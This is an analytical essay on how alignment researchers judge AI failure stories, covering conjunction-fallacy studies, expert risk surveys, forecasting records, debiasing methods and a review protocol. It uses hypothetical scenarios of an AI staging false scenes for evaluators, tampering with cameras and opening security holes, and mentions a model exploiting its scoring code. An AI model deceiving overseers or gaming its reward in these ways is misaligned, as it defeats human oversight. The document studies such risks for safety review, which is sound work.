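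Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to hinder its development. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, using the midpoint of each range. Of these people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time, and 6 chose a lower one. The change looks larger when measured by the median, which moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range.

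People who already knew the arguments changed their estimates less:

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This fits Tversky and Kahneman's finding that mentioning a cause raises people's estimates less when they would have thought of it anyway, but it fits equally well with newcomers learning something true. Alignment reviewers resemble the last two groups, so the table gives some reason to expect that a familiar failure story will move them little, though it can't show how they would react to a new one.

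The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much the estimates would have risen after an hour of discussion that made no case for extinction. Attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey. If people the talk didn't persuade were more likely to leave early, the results from the remaining 89 would overstate its effect. Those 89 had also chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their initial median estimate was ten times that of AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. Above all, the event combined stories with arguments and objections, so the rise can't be attributed to narrative detail.

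*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a much smaller experiment that did compare two groups. Forty-two people from an online discussion group estimated the probability of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being the US president and hearing from advisers that China had made an AI breakthrough. Imagining this crisis may have made cooperation seem more likely. With about 21 people in each group, this is only a hint, but it is useful because people had imagined conflict, not cooperation. A failure story might similarly make a reviewer more confident that somebody would prevent the disaster.

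### A narrower question with a higher answer

The closest thing to a conjunction error about AI comes from surveys of machine learning researchers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. It asked others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second question is narrower because it leaves out catastrophes that people cause with AI they do control, such as by deliberately releasing a weapon.

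Katja Grace and colleagues asked both questions again in 2023 and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The average and number of respondents below are from the 2023 survey.

| Question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Average | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 10% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |

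In both years, the narrower question received the higher median. AI Impacts suggested that the 2022 result could be noise, since different people answered each question, or could come from respondents judging probability by resemblance, as in the Linda problem.

The result recurred, so noise is a less likely explanation. The standard deviation of answers to the narrower question in 2023 was 26 percentage points. If answers to the broader question were about as spread out, a gap of 3.2 points between the averages would arise by chance only about 1 time in 100. But the doubling of the median probably exaggerates the effect, since the average rose by only about a fifth. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when fairly few of them change their answers.

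As with the forecasts about Poland, the narrower question includes a cause that makes the outcome easier to explain. The gap doesn't show which group was wrong, because the mention of losing control may have reminded one group of a danger the other overlooked.

The surveys are still the best available evidence that naming a cause raises probability estimates about AI among people who know the technology. They are weaker evidence about failure stories, because this question added only one detail and such stories contain many. Most respondents were also not alignment researchers, and none were checking the catastrophe for contradictions.

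### What the record of AI forecasts can show

Nobody can yet check whether these estimates of extinction were too high or too low, but some forecasts of AI progress can now be checked. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

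Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent probability to the progress that occurred on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, and experts had given it 24.6 percent. The largest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3 percent and experts at 8.6 percent. Both groups were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate all technology.

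Forecasts made closer to the event did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions of 421 people, most of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task within about 15 years. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best result was 40.7 percent. They overestimated progress on a programming test (88 percent predicted, 80.9 percent achieved) and underestimated it on a test of hacking skills (62 percent predicted, 82 percent achieved). They expected leading AI companies to have about half the revenue those companies actually earned, and gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

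People underestimated AI in these forecasts, but that doesn't show that they also underestimate the probability of stories in which it causes disaster. The forecasts concern how capable AI becomes, and a failure story also claims that a capable system will behave in a particular way. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 25 percent chance that AI will become capable of staging a false scene for the cameras, and a 40 percent chance that a system trained by the proposed method would do so if it could. The reviewer puts the story's probability at 10 percent. If the capability then arrives, the estimate should rise to 40 percent. But the correct probability that the system would stage the scene might be 90 percent or 1 percent, and we couldn't learn which from a mathematics score.

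The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. A reviewer therefore can't use accuracy on those questions, such as the one about the Olympiad, to decide which risk estimates to trust.

The record does change how reviewers should judge one kind of story. A reviewer who dismissed a failure story in 2022 because it required an AI to do expert mathematics should look at it again. That objection no longer holds, but the rest of the story needs the same scrutiny as before.

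### An experiment on reviewers

None of these studies asked alignment researchers to judge matched versions of the same failure story. To run such an experiment, the experimenters would need to know beforehand how coherent each story was, and they could never be sure of that for a story about the real world. They could instead invent a small world like the diamond vault, with a page of rules that states what each device can do and how the devices connect.

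A single rule could then determine whether a story is coherent. The camera is on the building's network in one copy of the rules and has no network connection in the other. The same story, in which the system takes over the camera through the network, is coherent under the first copy and impossible under the second.

Each story would have three versions. The bare version would state only the essential steps. The detailed version would add a motive and a method that fit the story, while the padded version would add the same number of words of irrelevant details, such as dates and the color of the vault door. Comparing the detailed and padded versions would separate the effect of fitting detail from the effect of length. Three versions and two sets of rules make six combinations. A reviewer could judge 24 stories, four in each combination, without seeing two versions of the same one.

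The experimenters would put different questions to separate groups of reviewers, so that a search for contradictions didn't influence anyone's probabilities:

- One group would decide whether each story contradicts the rules, and point to the contradiction if so.
- Another would estimate the probability that the story happens if a developer follows the proposal, and then rate how much it concerns them.

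For the first group, the value of detail depends on how it changes the shares of coherent and incoherent stories that reviewers accept. Suppose that half the stories are coherent and that reviewers judge the bare ones as well as the careful reviewer described earlier, accepting 90 percent of the coherent stories and 30 percent of the incoherent ones. An accepted story then has a 75 percent chance of being coherent. If detail cut the share of incoherent stories accepted to 15 percent and left the share of coherent ones unchanged, that chance would rise to 86 percent, and detail would be working as the test Christiano hopes for. If reviewers instead accepted 95 percent of the coherent detailed stories and 50 percent of the incoherent ones, they would accept more stories overall, but the chance that an accepted story was coherent would fall to about 66 percent.

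Unlike the forecasts for 1983, the probability estimates could be checked against a fixed standard. A story that breaks the rules has a probability of zero, so any estimate above zero is wrong by a known amount. For coherent stories, if the average estimate were higher for the detailed version than for the bare one, that would be a conjunction effect. The ratings of concern would show whether Ward's result extends to reviewers, and whether detail can worry them without changing their probability estimates.

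A further comparison could test whether it matters if reviewers ask for the detail or are given it. Some reviewers would receive the detailed story at once. Others would start with the bare story and choose three questions, which an experimenter would answer from a prepared list. If the second group caught more of the impossible stories, that would support the idea that detail is a better test when a builder demands it than when a breaker volunteers it.

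Recruiting enough people would be the main obstacle. The experimenters would need about 160 judgments of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 45 percent in the share of incoherent stories accepted. At four judgments per person, the first group alone would need at least 40 reviewers, and probably more, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. Field reached about ten safety researchers. Graduate students in machine learning would be easier to find, and the physicians in Tversky and Kahneman's study give some reason to think that experts would make similar errors. But students have had less practice at criticizing proposals.

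The task would be easier than real review, like the search for flaws in short stories, because every relevant fact would be on the page. If fitting details still led reviewers to accept impossible stories, the problem would probably be at least as serious in ordinary reviews. If reviewers caught nearly all of the impossible stories, the result would be harder to apply to ordinary reviews, because someone who can check a story against a page of rules may not be able to check it against the real world.

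## Procedures that could correct the judgments

A review group can change how it works before that experiment is done. Psychologists have tested several ways to reduce errors like these, though on heart attacks, baseball and project plans rather than AI. Some remedies make people doubt a failure story and others help them find more failures, so a group that adopts only one kind could make its review too lax or too harsh.

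### Counting cases

Tversky and Kahneman found ways to make the conjunction fallacy nearly disappear in a problem about a health survey of men in British Columbia. They asked 147 students to estimate what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Although the second group is part of the first, 65 percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second.

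The researchers then tested two changes, separately and together. One was to have students first estimate how many of the men were over 55, and the other was to ask for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages. The table shows the share of students who committed the fallacy.

| | Percentages | Numbers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 65% | 25% |
| Men over 55 estimated first | 31% | 11% |

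Tversky and Kahneman think that counting individual men helps people picture one group inside another. Arguments and bets worked much less well on the Linda problem, leaving most people's answers unchanged. Counting also helps only when the same person sees both questions. When Chandrashekar and colleagues asked separate groups about 100 people like Linda, the more detailed description still got higher estimates, because nobody had two numbers to compare.

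A health survey counts real men, but nobody has ever followed an alignment proposal with a system far more capable than people. Counting imagined cases can still make sense, because the laws of probability also apply to events that happen only once. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of the man sitting next to you on a plane. The chance that he is unmarried equals the chance that he is a bachelor plus the chance that he is divorced or widowed, even though he is only one man. A reviewer can therefore use imagined cases to keep estimates consistent, but those cases provide no evidence about how many would end badly.

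It is better for a reviewer to imagine 100 ways the world could be, given what the reviewer knows, with one developer following the proposal in each, than to imagine 100 developers following it in the same world. A reviewer who imagines them in the same world may treat them as 100 separate gambles. If the main uncertainty is whether training produces alien concepts, the answer may be the same for all of them.

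### Scoring the general failure as well

A breaker usually tells one version of a story. Tversky and Kahneman noted that even a sophisticated judge who looks at a single event can hardly be sure that no narrower event would seem more likely. Reviewers can make the comparison easier by scoring three statements on the same page:

- the system tampers with the cameras, by any route;
- the system opens a security hole through its configuration files, whether or not it touches the cameras;
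- the system does both.

The second line matters because seeing the general and detailed versions together isn't enough. Most students who saw both statements about Linda still made the error, as did most who answered the original two questions about heart attacks. Estimating the added part cut the error rate by about half.

This form can make review either harsher or laxer. If a reviewer gives the general failure 2 percent and the detailed version 5 percent, they could fix the contradiction by lowering the second figure or raising the first. The health-survey experiments measured only whether people's figures were consistent, so they can't show which correction is usually right.

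### Explaining another outcome

A reviewer who has explained how a proposal fails could then explain how it works. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) tested this remedy on 115 baseball fans during the 1993 season. The fans read about the seven teams in one division. Some explained how the Montreal Expos might have finished first, and some of those also explained how another team might have. All the fans then estimated the Expos' chance of winning the division.

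| Outcomes explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos only | 69% |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of the fan's choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% |

Explaining a second winner removed nearly all of the effect, except when that winner was the Florida Marlins, a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last. Finding one reasonable alternative apparently led people to think of others. Fans who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs ranked that team no higher than other fans did, but they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher. Nobody had told them to consider the Phillies, who were leading the division and went on to win it.

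In an earlier experiment by Hirt and Markman, the order in which people gave two explanations made no difference. That conflicts with Hoch's finding that people lean toward whichever side they consider first, so a group might vary the order to be safe.

The remedy removes the influence of the first explanation but doesn't make the estimate accurate. Fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46 percent chance, yet on average they ranked the Phillies slightly higher. If they would also have given the Phillies at least 46 percent, at most 8 percent would have remained for the other five teams.

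The builder's reply in the vault game already supplies an alternative when it describes how training could lead to the honest reporter. The results with the Marlins suggest that a weak reply may be almost as bad as none, so a reviewer should look for the best account of success, even if the builder didn't offer it. Reviewers should also write the account themselves, as the fans did, because Hirt and Markman didn't test whether reading someone else's account works as well.

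After reading a failure story, reviewers can explain how a different outcome might occur, which should make their review less strict. If they have read a builder's detailed account of success, they can explain how a failure might occur, which should make it stricter. Neither exercise changes the verdict under Christiano's worst-case rule unless it exposes a contradiction.

### Imagining that the failure has already happened

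A premortem is a meeting in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized it in 2007 with his article *Performing a Project Premortem* in Harvard Business Review. The article cites a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as evidence that imagining an outcome has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly naming its causes.

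Collins reports in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess the quality of those reasons. If someone looking for failures lists 13 instead of 10, but the extra three are all impossible, the additions don't improve the search.

Collins describes a later experiment that did try to measure quality. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave 101 experienced program managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel that didn't know which method a team had used scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. The panel's plausibility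 scores could suffer from the biases at issue here. But the plan came from a real case, and the premortem teams were also better at finding the surprising problems that had occurred in it.

A premortem also changes people's confidence in a plan. In a 2010 study by Veinott and colleagues, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. The premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. But when the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. A review group could become too confident after fixing the failures it has just imagined.

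Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that premortems reduced overconfidence but also made people more likely to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. An AI developer might blame a thief or a careless customer and never question the training method. Asking for at least one cause in the training method would be a simple precaution, though Gandhi's results don't show that it would work.

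Premortems should reduce false acceptances because they help people find failures they would otherwise miss. They may also increase false rejections. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* argues that supposing a possibility is true tends to raise confidence in it. Reviewers can limit this risk by using the premortem only to find stories and having someone who didn't take part estimate how likely those stories are.

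### Several reviewers working separately

In Klein's premortem, people write down their reasons alone before anyone speaks, so the first speaker can't steer the others. Reviewers could likewise write down their judgments of a failure story before discussing it. Their disagreements would show how much a verdict depends on who reviews the proposal, which nobody knows in the case of ARC's prizes.

Separate judgments don't cancel an error that everyone shares. If three careful reviewers each accept 90 percent of coherent stories and 30 percent of incoherent ones, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will accept 97 percent of the coherent stories and 22 percent of the incoherent ones. When half the stories are coherent, 82 percent of those accepted by the majority will be coherent, compared with 75 percent for one reviewer.

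Suppose that fitting details lead each reviewer to accept 80 percent of incoherent stories. A majority vote of three reviewers will accept about 90 percent of them, which is worse than one reviewer would do, because voting strengthens whichever answer most reviewers already favor.

When a group checks a story for contradictions, a reviewer who finds one can show it to the others for them to check, so the group doesn't have to vote. If three careful reviewers each miss 30 percent of contradictions, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same one 2.7 percent of the time. In practice, they may all overlook the same persuasive step, so giving each reviewer a different part of the story to attack would help more than having all three read it in the same way.

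### Planted stories

A group can measure how often it accepts incoherent stories by mixing some into its ordinary reviews. It can use stories that people have already refuted, such as Christiano's story about an AI that simulates every atom, changed enough that nobody recognizes them. It can also alter a good story so that a later step contradicts an earlier one, as Sclar and colleagues did with fiction.

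Reviewers who know about the planted stories may become suspicious of everything and dismiss real dangers. The group therefore needs to plant coherent stories as well. It can base these on failures that have already happened, since it can't be certain that an imagined failure is coherent. For example, the organizers could take a real incident in which a model exploited an error in its scoring code, change the details, and present it as a prediction.

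Estimating reviewers' error rates requires a fairly large number of stories. If reviewers accept 6 of 20 planted incoherent stories, the best estimate of their error rate is 30 percent, but the true rate could reasonably be from 12 to 54 percent. If they also accept 90 percent of coherent stories and start from even odds that a story is coherent, an accepted story has a 62 to 88 percent chance of being coherent. If they accept 30 of 100 planted stories instead, that range narrows to 69 to 81 percent.

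In the closest of the experiments above, fans who explained a first-place finish by the Marlins still ranked them last or nearly last. This is mildly reassuring, because it shows that people don't come to believe every story they have to explain. But the fans already knew that the Marlins were weak, and a planted contradiction would be hidden. A group's results may also overstate its real performance, because the organizers can plant only contradictions that somebody has found.

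Planting incoherent stories and real incidents among the stories a group judges can show whether the group is too credulous or too skeptical. A group that accepts many of the incoherent stories should trust its acceptances less, and one that dismisses many of the real incidents should trust its rejections less.

### Writing verdicts down

People find it hard to judge their past predictions once they know what happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a classic paper, Fischhoff (2003) reports that being told of an outcome made people think it had been more likely all along, whether or not it had really happened. It also changed which facts seemed relevant to them. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth examined how people remember the probabilities they once gave to events, and pointed out that checking past predictions is a logical first step toward better ones.

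A reviewer should write down the verdict, the probabilities and the step that seemed weakest before anyone runs an experiment. Some of these predictions can be scored fairly soon. For example, the reviewer might give a 20 percent chance that somebody finds a contradiction in the story within a year, or that a small model trained on a toy vault learns to tell viewers what they would believe. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A 20 percent forecast scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't.

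Such records can show that a reviewer was wrong to accept a story if a contradiction is found later, but a year without one doesn't show that the story was coherent. No one can score a forecast of catastrophe in time to use the result, and accuracy on short-term questions may be a poor guide to accuracy on long-term ones, as the forecasting tournament showed.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models could judge far more stories than people can, and a reviewer could start a fresh conversation for each version of a story so that one answer doesn't influence the next. The models also seem to commit the plain conjunction fallacy less often than people do. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a task that people had already done. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*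 (Jhang, 2026) quotes figures showing that GPT-5 committed the fallacy in 18.8 percent of judgments, compared with 58.5 percent for people.

Jhang also tested newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 20 character sketches. One sketch described Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher. The plain statement was that he drives a long-haul truck, and the detailed one added that he belongs to a birdwatching club. Four model setups rated the detailed statement 2.3 to 3.4 points higher, relative to the plain one, when the questions came in separate conversations than when they came together. This effect is small, but it resembles the difference between people who see one version and people who see both. Even with separate questions, two of the four setups rated the detailed statement lower on average, as the conjunction rule requires.

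A model that answers famous problems correctly may still fail on new ones. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns quick choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev answered a classic conjunction problem correctly all 500 times, then got an adapted version wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95 percent. Across 30 new problems, it was wrong 54 percent of the time, and its error rate varied with the order of the answers. A slower model that reasons in writing may do better, but *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which the famous Linda problem seems to have confused such a model when it answered an altered version. That version stated that Linda was a feminist, which made the question trivial.

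The wording of the question can also determine whether a model reviewer seems harsh. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability that various plans would succeed and, separately, that they would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, but the total was higher for 14 models and lower for the other two. GPT-5.4's answers totaled about 110% on average. Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100% optimism, but it could equally mean that a model overstates the probability of whichever outcome it is asked about. Such a model would seem harsh when asked whether a proposal will fail and lenient when asked whether it will work, so a review group should ask both questions.

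In the same study, five models violated the conjunction rule on at most 10 percent of items. Yet one sentence of favorable background, such as a founder's ten years of experience, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points in the two models tested. Some increase was reasonable, because experience is real evidence. But a model can obey the conjunction rule and still give too much weight to a detail that a breaker has chosen.

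Other weaknesses are closer to the task of checking failure stories:

- *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that the probabilities models assign to sentences don't reliably separate impossible events from merely unlikely ones. They did worse when the impossible word was closely related to the rest of the sentence, which is how a fitting detail might hide a contradiction. But assigning a probability to a sentence is different from answering a question about whether it could be true.
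- *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that misleading arguments made models worse at probability problems, especially when the argument came from another model's wrong answer. A model reviewing stories by a model breaker would face many such arguments.
- Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) found that most of the more than 20 models they tested followed rules more strictly than people, who seemed to allow for causes that the problem didn't mention. A model like that might give too little weight to failures left off the list.

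A model's errors may also overlap with those of the people it checks. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that as models get stronger, a theory of human reasoning predicts a larger share of their remaining logical errors. Using ten copies of the same model also does not provide ten independent reviews. Before relying on a model, a group should give it the same planted stories as its human reviewers and see whether it catches contradictions that they miss.

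### A protocol for the camera story

A group reviewing the plain human feedback proposal could combine these steps as follows.

1. Before hearing any failure story, each reviewer writes down the probability that the proposal ends badly.
2. Two or three people who won't estimate probabilities later suppose that the evaluators watched a false scene for a year. Working alone, they write down how it happened, including at least one cause inside the training method. The breaker turns the best idea into a story, in a bare version and a detailed one.
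3. The builder asks for more detail wherever the story looks weakest. Reviewers look for contradictions separately, then show each other what they find. Planted stories go through the same check. A reviewer who follows the worst-case rule gives a verdict here.
4. Reviewers who also want a probability write an account of how the same training could produce a system that leaves the cameras alone.
5. They imagine 100 ways the world could be and count those in which the system tampers with the cameras by any route, opens a security hole through its configuration files, or does both. They also count those in which the proposal fails without any tampering, including in ways that nobody has described.
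6. They record every answer and set a date to score the predictions that experiments can test.

Suppose a reviewer who read only the detailed story would give it a probability of 6 percent. On the form, the same reviewer counts, out of 100 cases, 5 of tampering, 4 of a security hole and 1 of both, plus 7 of other failures. The estimate for the detailed story falls from 6 percent to 1 percent, but the estimate for the whole proposal is 12 percent. If the reviewer accepts risks of up to 10 percent and had treated the story as the whole risk, using the form would change the verdict from acceptance to rejection.

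If 2 cases in 100 involved tampering and 2 involved other failures, the total failure rate would be 4 percent. A reviewer with a limit of 5 percent would then accept a proposal they would have rejected based on the detailed story alone.

A group with only an hour could skip the premortem and the planted stories, but it should still check for contradictions before anyone estimates a probability. A reviewer who has already called a story likely may not look hard for a reason it can't happen.
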